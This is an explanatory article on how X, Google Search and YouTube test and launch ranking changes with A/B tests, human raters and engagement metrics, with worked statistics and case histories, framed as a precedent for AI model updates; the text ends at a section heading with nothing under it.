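# Metric-driven launch processes at social media platforms as a precedent for AI model updates

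## How a platform tests and ships a ranking change

Search engines, video sites and social networks hold far more material than anyone can look at, so software chooses which items each user sees and in what order. Engineers constantly alter the formula or models that make these choices, and each alteration is called a ranking change. Large platforms normally test a ranking change with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which one group of users gets the changed product while another keeps the existing one. The company compares the two groups on a few measured quantities (metrics), then either launches the change to everybody or drops it. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's standard textbook on online experiments, reports that companies such as Google, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year.

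An update to an AI model goes through a similar process. The developer trains a new version, compares it with the old one on stored examples and often on a share of live users, and uses the results to decide whether to replace the old version for everyone. Unlike a ranking change, which mostly reorders content that other people made, a model update changes the answers themselves.

### How an item gets its score

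The feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because the company has published much of the code. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August 2026 release included the parameters that weigh the different signals, though X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

When a user opens the app, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts, for every candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions. The list in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* runs from liking, replying and following the author to muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability $P_i$ by a ranking weight $w_i$, which is positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome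 ones, and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

X itself describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. For the weights there is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code with the help of AI. It counts about sixty predictions per post and gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. A copied link weighs 40 times as much as a like, a ratio that Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also reports. Here are two posts with those four weights and some invented probabilities:

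| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.097 | | 0.093 |

Post A scores slightly higher. If an engineer raises the reply weight from 5 to 6, post B overtakes it, 0.123 to 0.107, even though the posts and the predictions haven't changed. This is about as small as a ranking change gets, and the rest of this section uses it as the example.

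These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of reports a post has already received. JOPR points out that it is therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so a report needs a very large weight for its tiny probability to affect the score.

The software then adjusts the sum. For instance, it reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow to 75%. It then sorts the remaining posts and shows the user about 35. Web search works similarly, but the user has typed a query, so the models mostly estimate how well each page answers it.

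People choose many of the weights by hand. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, a paper from Facebook, explain that such parameters interact in ways nobody can work out in advance and that only an A/B test can measure the outcome. Because each test takes time and needs users, many systems run on constants that somebody chose after limited manual tuning, though LinkedIn and Facebook have since automated part of that choice. The constants also change, so the table shows them at only one point in time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), platforms tweak their weights frequently. Mick, an outside reader who keeps running notes on X's code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, records the weight for "not interested" going from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in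 four steps.

### From an idea to a live test

A ranking change starts with somebody's hunch. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a small boost for posts between people who follow each other. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, he said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a fight among strangers. The August code appears to include the same change, adding a bonus of 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts between mutual followers.

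The next step is offline evaluation. Engineers run the new formula on stored records of what users saw and did, and check whether it would have placed the items that people acted on nearer the top. This is quick and puts no user at risk, but *Recommender Systems (2023)*, a primer on the field, notes that offline results often correlate weakly, or not at all, with the results of live tests. One reason is that the records only contain reactions to items the old formula showed. Companies still use offline evaluation to screen changes because they can run only so many live tests at once. Usually an engineer decides which changes go on to live testing.

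*A/B Testing*, a 2023 review of 141 studies by Quin, Weyns and colleagues, divides a live test into design, execution and evaluation phases. In the design phase, people choose the hypothesis, the users to sample, the duration and the metrics. In the example, the team might predict that a reply weight of 6 will get more people to reply, and plan a two-week test with a million users in each group. Its primary metric, the quantity the change is meant to raise, would be the share of users who write at least one reply. The team would also choose guardrail metrics, quantities that the change must not worsen beyond a set limit, such as the share of users who report a post or the time the feed takes to load.

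Software runs the test by fixed rules. It assigns users to groups at random, so that apart from the change itself, the groups differ only by chance. It also monitors the results as they arrive. A team that checks an ordinary significance test every day and stops at the first good result will find effects that do not exist. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences (2022)* develops tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results, and reanalyses three Netflix experiments with them. Netflix wants such methods so that it can shut off harmful changes quickly and end successful tests early, though stopping early makes small effects harder to detect.

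### The arithmetic of one test

Suppose that 10% of users write a reply in a normal fortnight. Each group of 1,000,000 should then contain about 100,000 repliers, but even with identical products the two counts would differ somewhat by chance. How much they differ depends on the spread between individual users. For a yes-or-no metric with rate $p$ the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, here 0.3. The standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ users each, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, set it out, is

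$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n} = 0.3 \times \sqrt{2/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00042$$

or 0.042 percentage points. In people, that is about 420 repliers.

Analysts conventionally call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in only 5% of tests when a change has no effect. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the threshold only half the time, because chance lowers the measured value as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard of statistical power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. That is 0.12 percentage points, or 1.2% of the 10% baseline, enough to raise the number of repliers from 100,000 to 101,200.

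If the true effect were a relative 0.05%, the change would add only fifty repliers, against chance variation of around 420. The test would show a significant gain in about 3% of runs, a significant loss in about 2%, and no significant effect in the rest. To detect such an effect reliably, the team would need about 576 million users in each group. Any significant gain would also overstate the true effect at least sixteenfold, because no measured gain below 0.8% can reach significance here. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse.

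An experiment with a million users per group is very large for most purposes, but it can still miss both harms and gains that matter to a company with a billion users.

### Review, rollout and holdout

When the test ends, the team has results for one metric it hoped to raise and several it hoped not to damage. Letham and colleagues treat this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the goal is to improve the objective as much as possible while keeping every other metric within its limit. In their examples, sharper images use more mobile data, and a larger cache speeds up an app but makes it less reliable on some phones.

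People set the limits and also decide how to apply them, so two teams can reach opposite decisions from the same data. A lenient team passes a change if the test finds no significant decline in the guardrail metric. In the test above, if a guardrail metric with the same 10% baseline truly fell by 0.5%, this rule would still pass the change almost four times in five. A stricter team accepts a change only if the data show a high enough probability that it stays within the limit.

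The change then goes to launch review, where people or a fixed rule decide whether it ships. A fixed rule works well enough when the primary metric rises and nothing else moves, but less well when replies rise by 2% and user reports rise too. Letham and colleagues found that when a choice will have lasting effects, teams often prefer to make it by hand, using their own sense of the trade-offs and the uncertainty, while a system that tunes itself in a closed loop needs a rigid criterion. Human reviewers can also, at least in principle, object to something nobody thought to measure. Companies vary greatly in how much weight they give such an objection when the metrics look good.

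Platforms usually release an approved change in stages, for example to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. Automatic alarms monitor measures such as crashes and loading times. If one crosses its threshold, software can restore the old version without human approval, while people handle less obvious complaints. The stages mainly catch faults that appear only under full load, and they measure the change's benefit no better than the earlier test did.

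Some companies also keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for a long time while everyone else receives successive launches. This lets the company detect small losses that add up across launches. A hundred launches that each lowered a guardrail metric by 0.05% would together lower it by almost 5%, though each would have looked harmless in its own test. A comparison with the holdout group would reveal the total loss, which would be more than eleven standard errors with a million users in each group. Google has measured such cumulative effects for its ads, and Facebook for its notifications. Holdouts are inconvenient to run because the users in them miss real improvements and engineers have to maintain old code. X's published code has a related mechanism that can withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments, but JOPR found that the percentage is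 set to zero in the public version.

### Why companies trust tests over judgement

The published record suggests that platforms need this testing because even experienced people mostly can't tell good changes from bad ones by looking. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that at Microsoft, a third of tested ideas significantly improved the metric they were meant to improve, a third made no detectable difference and a third made it significantly worse, though someone had believed in each idea enough to build it. People also underrate good ideas. Staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing underrated the best revenue idea in the product's history until a test showed that it raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States.

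Microsoft's success rate of one third is at the high end. Kohavi and colleagues list rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They warn that the companies count differently and that nobody knows the true rates, so the figures are rough. Low rates probably also reflect mature products, where earlier teams have already found the easy gains.

When few ideas work, a larger share of winning tests are false positives. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, each with 80% power, and 10% of its ideas help. Of the 100 good ideas, 80 show up as wins. Assuming the other 900 have no effect, about 22 of them also show up as wins by chance, so about 22% of the apparent wins do nothing. If the tests are too small and power drops to 20%, more than half of the wins are false. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want surprising results repeated before anyone believes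 them, and sceptical readers may want the size of any single reported gain confirmed in the same way.

In these success rates, a change counts as a success if it improved the criterion the company had chosen. The rates are good evidence that experts predict metrics badly, but much weaker evidence about whether experts misjudge what is good for users. An A/B test can address that question only through whatever it measures.

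### Why the metric is usually engagement

For practical reasons, the platform most often measures short-run engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. A like arrives within seconds, but it takes a year to find out whether someone is still glad of the service a year later. The platform also records clicks anyway, while surveys cost money and most people ignore them. Finally, a test like the one above needs a movement of about 1% within two weeks. Clicks and replies move that much when the ranking changes, but the number of cancelled accounts rarely does.

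Engagement is a measurable proxy for what users want, and no user wants it for its own sake. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X had a new ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and shared a chart of "daily user active seconds", which he said was reaching new highs almost every day. Such a chart does not distinguish time spent on an outrageous claim from time spent on a useful explanation, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* objected that the first can hold attention as well as the second.

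Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A higher reply weight, for example, promotes friends' posts, interesting questions and provocations, because people reply to all three. Users then notice what spreads and start writing posts to get replies, which makes a reply an even weaker sign that the reader was glad to see the post. X seems to have had this problem. According to Mick, the company later added labels for posts that push people to reply, with a note that the ranking does not count predicted replies for labeled posts, though he could not confirm that this exclusion was turned on.

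Some companies know about the problem and also use experiments to choose their proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments (2025)* describes how Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to find which launch rule would have produced the greatest cumulative gain in its "north star" metric, the long-term quantity the company cares about. A new proxy, a weighted mix of several short-run metrics, beat the existing one. Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests. This method is better than picking a proxy by feel, but it takes the north star as given. If that metric is a poor stand-in for what users want, a better proxy will only follow it more closely.

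## Google Search: human raters, live experiments and launch approval

Google uses human ratings as well as users' clicks to decide whether a change to Search is an improvement. More than 10,000 people around the world, called quality raters, score search results against written guidelines. Reviewers consider those scores alongside the results of live experiments before they approve a launch. Having trained people judge the results directly seems like an obvious remedy if the problem with engagement is that it is only a proxy for what users want. Google has used this method for many years, with some successes and some well-documented failures.

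### From proposal to launch

Google engineer Paul Haahr described how the company develops and launches changes to Search in a 2016 talk, and Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* provides notes on it. An engineer starts with an idea, which might be to make recipe searches favour pages with clear step-by-step instructions. The engineer then writes the code, runs experiments and analyses the results, repeating these steps until the change seems ready. A quantitative analyst writes a launch report, and a launch review decides whether to ship the change.

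In a video summarised by Search Engine Watch, Matt Cutts, another Google engineer, explained that raters have already marked many web addresses as good, bad or spam. The engineer testing the change can therefore begin by checking whether the pages it moves up had better ratings than the pages it moves down, and can look through the searches whose results changed most. This is a form of offline evaluation, and it covers only pages already rated.

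Google next collects fresh ratings. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes Google taking a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and showing raters two sets of results for each, one from the current system and one from the proposed one. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater opens every page and judges how well it serves somebody who typed those words. According to Haahr, this grade runs from "Fully Meets" down to "Fails to Meet". The rater also grades the page's own quality, which involves looking up whether the author has cooking credentials or a good reputation elsewhere. Hardly any users do that, so a rater can catch an attractive page by somebody who knows nothing about baking, even if it would get many clicks.

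In a side-by-side comparison, raters also choose between the two sets of results as a whole and explain their choice. This can expose faults that grades for single pages miss. For example, ten pages might each deserve a high grade but make a poor set of results if they all give the same recipe.

Raters have to guess what the person who typed the query wanted, whereas a live experiment tests the change on people who know. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company usually starts with 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group. An internal email from 2019 mentions a headline target of 1.85 billion, apparently daily users, so 0.1% would be nearly two million people, more than in the previous section's worked example. Analysts then look at many metrics, including what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long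 they take to click a result. A live test also shows whether the change slows the page down, which a rater is unlikely to notice. But behaviour can be ambiguous, since somebody who leaves without clicking may have given up or may have read the answer on the results page.

At the launch review, experienced engineers and data scientists examine all this evidence. Legal and privacy experts also take part and can object to a change that both raters and users like. In *Another look under the hood of search*, Singhal (2011) states the rule for the whole process, which is that Google won't launch a change unless the data show that it helps users. Taken literally, this is stricter than the lenient guardrail rule. It doesn't settle what happens when the evidence conflicts, for instance when raters prefer the new results but users click on them less. Google's public descriptions give no formula for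 that case, so presumably the reviewers debate it.

Ratings do not directly move any site up or down. Raters could never grade all of the hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages, so Google uses their ratings only to measure how well its ranking systems work. This keeps the ratings somewhat independent of the systems they evaluate. Click data are less independent, because Google uses them both to judge live experiments and to train some of its main ranking systems.

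### What the yearly counts mean

Google has published counts of its tests for several years. The first column below comes from *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* (Schwartz, 2017), the second from Sullivan, and the third from Google's page on testing. The last two rows are ratios of these counts.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 130,336 | 383,605 | 719,326 |
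| Side-by-side comparisons | 18,015 | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | 9,800 | over 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 1,653 | over 3,600 | 4,781 |
| Launches per 100 quality tests | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Launches per 100 live experiments | 17 | 21 | 28 |

Most of the "over 700,000 experiments" that Google claimed for 2023 were therefore rating tests. Live experiments, the kind described in section 1, made up about 2% of the total.

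Dividing launches by experiments does not give a reliable approval rate. In the last two rows of the table, by one measure Google became about half as likely to approve a change between 2016 and 2023, while by the other it became much more likely to. Sullivan comes close to treating the ratio as an approval rate when he compares 17,000 live experiments with 3,600 launches and concludes that only the best improvements get through.

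Neither ratio is based on a count of proposals. Engineers test, revise and test again, so a single proposal can go through dozens of experiments and still succeed. Some rating tests involve no proposal, since raters also check the quality of Google's existing results on an ongoing basis. Launches include new features and changes to the page's appearance, and Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, points out that the number of ranking changes is much smaller. Calculating an approval rate would require the number of proposals that reached launch review and the number that reviewers turned down. The published counts include neither, so they show that Google tests a great deal but don't establish that its reviewers are strict.

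The latest full set of figures is for 2023. Resoneo's *Google leak* gives more rating tests (894,660) and side-by-sides (148,038) for 2022 than for 2023, but fewer live experiments (13,280). Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year* reports that Google's John Mueller used the 2023 figures at an event in New York and said he imagined the following year was similar. He also suggested assuming that a test runs for about two weeks. On that assumption, 16,871 live experiments a year means roughly 650 at any moment. This fits reasonably well with the more than 800 experiments active in June 2025, according to a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments obtained for Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems*.

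### The information satisfaction score

Raters' grades also feed an internal measure of search quality called the IS score, short for "information satisfaction". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from an antitrust case over the deals that make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US Justice Department and a group of states brought the case in 2020, and the court ruled against Google in August 2024.

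Google's public descriptions of rating leave out the formula, but a simple invented version shows how grades can become a score. Let $g_k$ be the grade of the result in position $k$, from 0 to 100, and let $d_k$ be the weight of that position, with the top counting most:

$$S = \sum_k d_k\, g_k$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first three positions, results graded 60, 80 and 0 score 54. Swapping the first two results raises the score to 58. If a ranking change does this for 15 of 300 sampled queries and doesn't affect the rest, the average score rises by 0.2 points. Most ranking changes don't affect most searches, so even useful ones tend to move an average like this very little.

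The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives a sense of the IS score's scale. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. The opinion also describes a version called IS4, in which raters compare Google's results with those of other search engines, including Bing and DuckDuckGo. The score can therefore measure the size of a loss or the distance to a competitor, but people still make the launch decision.

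In 2020 Google deliberately made its results worse for about three months by degrading large parts of the ranking system. Quality fell by one IS point, twice the drop that losing Wikipedia would cause, but global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. This is probably the best evidence that a search company needs something like human ratings, because a revenue dip that small could easily have had some other cause. The court concluded that Google could let quality slip substantially without losing much money. If so, ratings could reveal a decline that the company had little financial reason to fix. Nayak objected that the relationship might not stay linear, and that a much larger drop in quality could drive away a lot more traffic.

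The opinion also describes aspects of search quality that the IS score does not measure. In 2017 Google found that for certain popular queries its results page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time, and that Bing's first result arrived sooner in 98% of cases. Google measured this delay separately from the IS score and started a programme to reduce it, which the court called a success. An exhibit that the court cites found Bing's desktop results comparable to Google's in relevance but put Bing ahead in overall preference, so people evidently cared about something besides relevance. Google also does not compare IS scores with TikTok or Amazon, because people use them so differently, so the score would not show whether either was serving people better.

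### When ratings pointed the wrong way

Haahr described two kinds of rating failure: raters give systematically bad grades, or their grades are fine but Google isn't measuring the right thing.

Haahr's example of the first kind was the query "Texas farm fertilizer". The results included a map to the manufacturer's headquarters, which raters might well grade highly because it matches the name. But somebody who wants fertiliser is very unlikely to want to drive to the head office, as Google learned from live experiments with real users. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Drill Into Search Quality Raters Results To Learn More* (2016) reports Haahr's explanation that engineers can also look at the individual ratings behind an average, and that doing so sometimes makes them reconsider a launch because the raters were not quite right.

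The second kind of problem was more serious. Between 2009 and 2011, people complained a lot about low-quality pages in Google's results, while Google's relevance scores kept rising. The cause was content farms, sites that turn out large numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. An article titled with the exact words of a query is relevant to it, even if the author knew nothing about the subject. Raters were judging relevance, as Google had asked, so each improvement in relevance could make the problem worse. The separate human ratings gave no protection against this, and the warning came from complaints outside the launch process. Google eventually developed another metric for quality.

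Google has also changed the guidelines. Google's *Updating our search quality rating* (2015) explains a revision made for a public that had largely moved to searching on phones. By Google's later account, it added detailed examples of misleading pages, hoaxes and unexpectedly offensive results in 2017. In 2020 it added guidance on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful answer, which raters had found especially hard to judge. For example, someone searching for a common word rarely wants its definition. These revisions matter because a mistake in the guidelines affects every rater, so averaging more grades won't reduce the error as it would with random disagreement.

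Goodhart's law applies to ratings as well as to clicks. Collins, who wrote up the same talk, quotes Haahr's remark that when people wonder why Google is doing something, the answer is often "to make it look more like what the rater guidelines say". The guidelines are therefore a target for Google's engineers and, because they are public, for anyone who wants a site to rank well. It is much easier for a site owner to add an impressive author biography than to acquire expertise. Still, the guidelines are probably a better target than clicks, because someone had to define a good result in writing, and outsiders can read and dispute that definition.

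### The 2019 dispute over query counts

Ratings help only if the people in charge care about them more than about another metric. In early 2019, with search revenue below plan, managers outside the search team pressed it to commit to targets for users and queries. The fullest record is Gomes's *Getting ridiculous* (2023), a chain of emails from February 2019, mainly between Ben Gomes, then head of Search, and his colleagues Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur. The emails became an exhibit in the antitrust trial.

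The chain begins with a request from finance for more daily desktop users, about two million in the United States and one million in Germany. Thakur refused to promise a precise figure. He argued that the ads team could adjust a model to reach a revenue target, but that Search had no similar way to control how many people used it. He added that Google's founders had separated search from ads for a good reason.

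Thakur then explained why even a target for queries was a bad idea, by comparing Search to a shopping mall. Stores stand for users' tasks, products viewed for queries, and purchases for ad clicks. A well-run mall helps people find what they need quickly, so they look at fewer products per visit but come back more often. Similarly, a better search engine may get fewer queries per task. Thakur expected this loss to be temporary because satisfied users would search more in the long run. A two-week test would record the loss but miss the later gain. Measuring that gain would take a long-running experiment like those Google has used for its ads.

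The company was nevertheless about to adopt a goal of 2% more commercial queries in 2019. Another manager had the number removed because she worried that a leak would raise investors' expectations, not out of concern for users. Thakur still expected to keep an internal goal for query growth. Fox thought Search's approach had served it well, and that the ads approach had produced two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches. But he saw no reason to reject features that increased queries if they looked good on other metrics, such as one that helped people return to an earlier shopping task. On 6 February Gomes wrote that the team was getting "too close to the money" and that he worried growth was "all we are thinking about".

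By then the ads side had raised a "code yellow", an internal alarm for an urgent problem. It lasted seven weeks, according to Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse*. Search Engine Journal quotes a plan from that period to start experiments that would push search suggestions towards the top of the list in Chrome's address bar. In emails from May 2019, released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), managers discussed whether to roll back a change and what else might "get us the queries back". At least one product decision therefore depended partly on the number of queries, and rater grades for web pages are of little use in a decision like that.

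In March Gomes had written that Google could increase queries in ways that were bad for users. If Google stopped correcting spelling, for example, many people would have to search twice. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports Gomes's testimony that he had listed such methods as examples of things Google would never do, and that he never sent one of the drafts to Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran ads at the time. The company also dropped queries as a metric. According to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*, Gomes told the court that counting queries does not lead a team to optimise the right things.

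The February email chain doesn't establish the cause of a decline in Search, although Gizmodo's headline presents the emails as an explanation for one. The chain contains no example of Google launching a ranking change that raters disliked. It does show senior people resisting a bad metric, which they could do partly because Search already defined and measured success differently. It also shows that this resistance depended on those particular people. Fox asked whether such requests were simply the "new reality" of their jobs.

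### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model, with search results for everyone in the United States. Within a couple of weeks people were sharing absurd examples, including advice to put glue in pizza and eat rocks. Liz Reid, by then head of Search, replied that Google had tested the feature extensively but that there was nothing quite like having millions of people use it (BusinessToday, *Google Defends AI Overview After Viral Search Mishaps*, 2024).

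In Google's post *AI Overviews*, Reid maintained that people who used the feature were more satisfied with their results and that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake. Search Engine Land adds that, in Google's internal tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google had long shown above its results. Reid attributed the real errors mostly to misread queries, missed nuances of language and subjects with little good information on the web. Google also complained that some people had been trying to provoke strange answers.

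Google's accuracy claim and the absurd answers can both be genuine, because average accuracy can be high even if a few answers are very bad. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is absurd. A rating task with 300 queries then has a 97% chance of containing no absurd answers, since $0.9999^{300} \approx 0.97$, but a billion answers would include about 100,000 absurd ones. A rater would immediately recognise the glue recipe as bad, but is unlikely ever to receive that query. A live experiment covers far more queries, but a user who leaves after reading a wrong answer can look the same in the data as one who leaves after reading a right answer. The two methods normally make up for each other's weaknesses, as they did with the fertiliser map, but both can miss rare errors in generated answers.

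Users can also recover from a bad result more easily in ordinary search. If one of ten links leads to a joke, the user can see where it came from and try another. An AI Overview may present the same joke as plain advice. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* called the launch of AI Overviews arguably Google's third significant botched launch of an AI product. The first involved a factual error in the 2023 demonstration of its chatbot Bard. Google's launch process had worked for ranking changes for two decades, but that experience did not fully transfer to a product that writes its own text.

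Google has continued to evaluate AI Overviews with much the same methods. The March 2025 version of Google's description of the feature mentions its search quality rating programme and side-by-side comparisons. A company document in the antitrust record, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, uses the same wording. These documents describe Google's procedure but don't provide an outside measurement of how often the answers are wrong.

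Google also cites usage. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, wrote that people were happier with the experience and were searching more than ever. They may be searching more because they have found new questions to ask, or because some need a second search to check or correct the first answer. In 2019, Gomes and Thakur objected to counting queries because of a similar concern about repeat searches.

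## YouTube: the change from views to watch time

Until 2012, engineers working on recommendations at YouTube, which Google owns, tried to increase views, the number of times people start a video. That year YouTube changed the goal to watch time, the total time people spend watching. The new metric dealt fairly well with misleading thumbnails. YouTube had been pursuing watch time for years when critics began to say that its recommendations spread conspiracy theories and extremism.

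### What counting views rewarded

Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, described the period in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Engineers had set machine-learning models to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But the team found that people were switching quickly from one video to the next. Somebody who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a huge punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight.

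A viewer who tried five misleading videos before finding the real footage added six views, while one who found it immediately added one. Google's Shashi Thakur later raised a similar objection to counting searches. In a post to video creators, YouTube conceded that its systems had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and it joked about cleavage in thumbnails. Some people were making a living from those clicks.

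In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." The argument lasted six months, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay retelling the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Goodrow reasoned that people who stay with a video are probably getting more out of it than people who leave. Longer viewing would also mean more advertising, which would attract more creators. YouTube's post to creators pointed out that households still watched several hours of television a day, so there was plenty of room to grow. From the start, watch time was both an estimate of viewers' satisfaction and a measure of the company's growth, which made it easy to miss cases where one increased without the other.

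### How two videos change places

Suppose YouTube has one free slot and two candidates for it. The expected watch time from showing a video is

$$E[\text{minutes}] = P(\text{click}) \times E[\text{minutes} \mid \text{click}]$$

With invented numbers for the fight example:

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight, knockout thumbnail | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
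| Footage of the fight | 8% | 4 | 0.32 |

Ranking by expected minutes watched instead of the chance of a click puts the footage ahead of the video of the man in his living room. For every 1,000 viewers, this change reduces views from 200 to 80 and increases watch time from 100 minutes to 320.

YouTube's post described a broader target, which also counted the videos people watched afterwards. If the footage leads to another 2 minutes of viewing, it is worth 8% × 6, or 0.48 minutes. A video with the same chance of a click that people watch for only 2 minutes, but that starts them on 8 more minutes of other videos, is worth 0.80 and would take the slot. This is why YouTube told creators that making videos shorter, to get more people to the end, wouldn't help them. It added that making them longer might not help either. (In practice YouTube's models learn how to combine such predictions from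 data, so nobody applies this formula by hand.)

YouTube launched the change on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. The team had accepted that it would lose views, but Goodrow recalled moments of panic before the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Creators phoned to report that something had broken. One, who had quit his job to make misleading videos, was afraid he could no longer pay his mortgage.

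Business Insider also cites a report that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison spans a year. If the figure is per view, it would also rise once the shortest views disappeared, even if nobody watched longer in total. The increase in total watch time is better evidence, although YouTube's post gives no number for it.

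This launch failed badly by the old standard because it cut views, the primary metric, by a fifth. People at YouTube couldn't test whether views or watch time mattered more, so they had to decide by debating how valuable a view was.

### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. Reaching it in four years required growth of about 78% a year. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* dates the decision to that autumn and credits it to Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his deputies. Dinzeo's *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026) dates it to 2013.

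According to the essay on Doerr's book, the leaders divided the goal into quarterly targets and gave shares to individual teams, including search, the main app, living-room devices and gaming. A team could then judge a ranking change by how many minutes it contributed. Paul Covington, a Google engineer who helped design the recommendation system, said at a 2017 conference that the product side chose a metric and the engineers increased it: "So it's not really left up to us." Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that YouTube used such company metrics for most business and technical decisions, including how it paid its staff.

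By 2016 each gain was very small. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, another summary of Doerr's book, reports 150 changes that year, each of which raised watch time by about 0.2%, for a compounded gain of about 35%. Nobody could notice a 0.2% difference by using the product, so the launch decisions must have depended heavily on measurement. If the standard deviation of people's watch time is twice the mean, which is only a guess, the method in section 1 requires about 16 million users per group to detect an effect that small reliably. YouTube had enough users for such a test.

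YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time in October 2016. Goodrow wrote in his February 2017 announcement, *You know what’s cool?*, that the milestone represented people's enjoyment of the videos. This treats watch time, a proxy for enjoyment, as enjoyment itself, although he has since been open about the difference.

### What YouTube reviewed besides watch time

Goodrow said in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, that YouTube runs an A/B test before almost every change. Each test lasts between a week and several months and measures hundreds of variables, with a confidence interval for each. The team checks whether people dismiss fewer videos or give more of them five stars, and how the change affects different channels. It also invites people in and asks them what they think.

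A team that measures hundreds of variables still has to decide how to weigh them. With 300 variables and 95% intervals, about 15 would appear to move by chance even if the change did nothing. Reviewers therefore need to know beforehand which movements matter, and the company goal is an obvious guide. A YouTube executive told VideoNuze that the company makes its critical product decisions in meetings called product reviews, which also cover whether something is ready to launch. An issue reaches the executive only after several lower levels have failed to settle it.

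YouTube sometimes accepted a loss of watch time. According to Shortform, the team always carefully calculated the loss first and asked whether it was justified. This practice is reasonable, but it favours effects that are already measured. An engineer can state that a proposal would reduce watch time by 0.3%, while a colleague who thinks it would keep some viewers from forming a false belief about vaccines has no comparable figure.

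A change expected to reduce watch time could also end up raising it. In 2015 YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid videos on its home page. Goodrow reported on YouTube's blog in 2021 that demoting such content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not limiting it. That is as much as two or three typical launches in 2016. He doesn't give the result after the first two weeks, which would show whether a shorter test would have missed the gain.

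### Warnings that managers turned down

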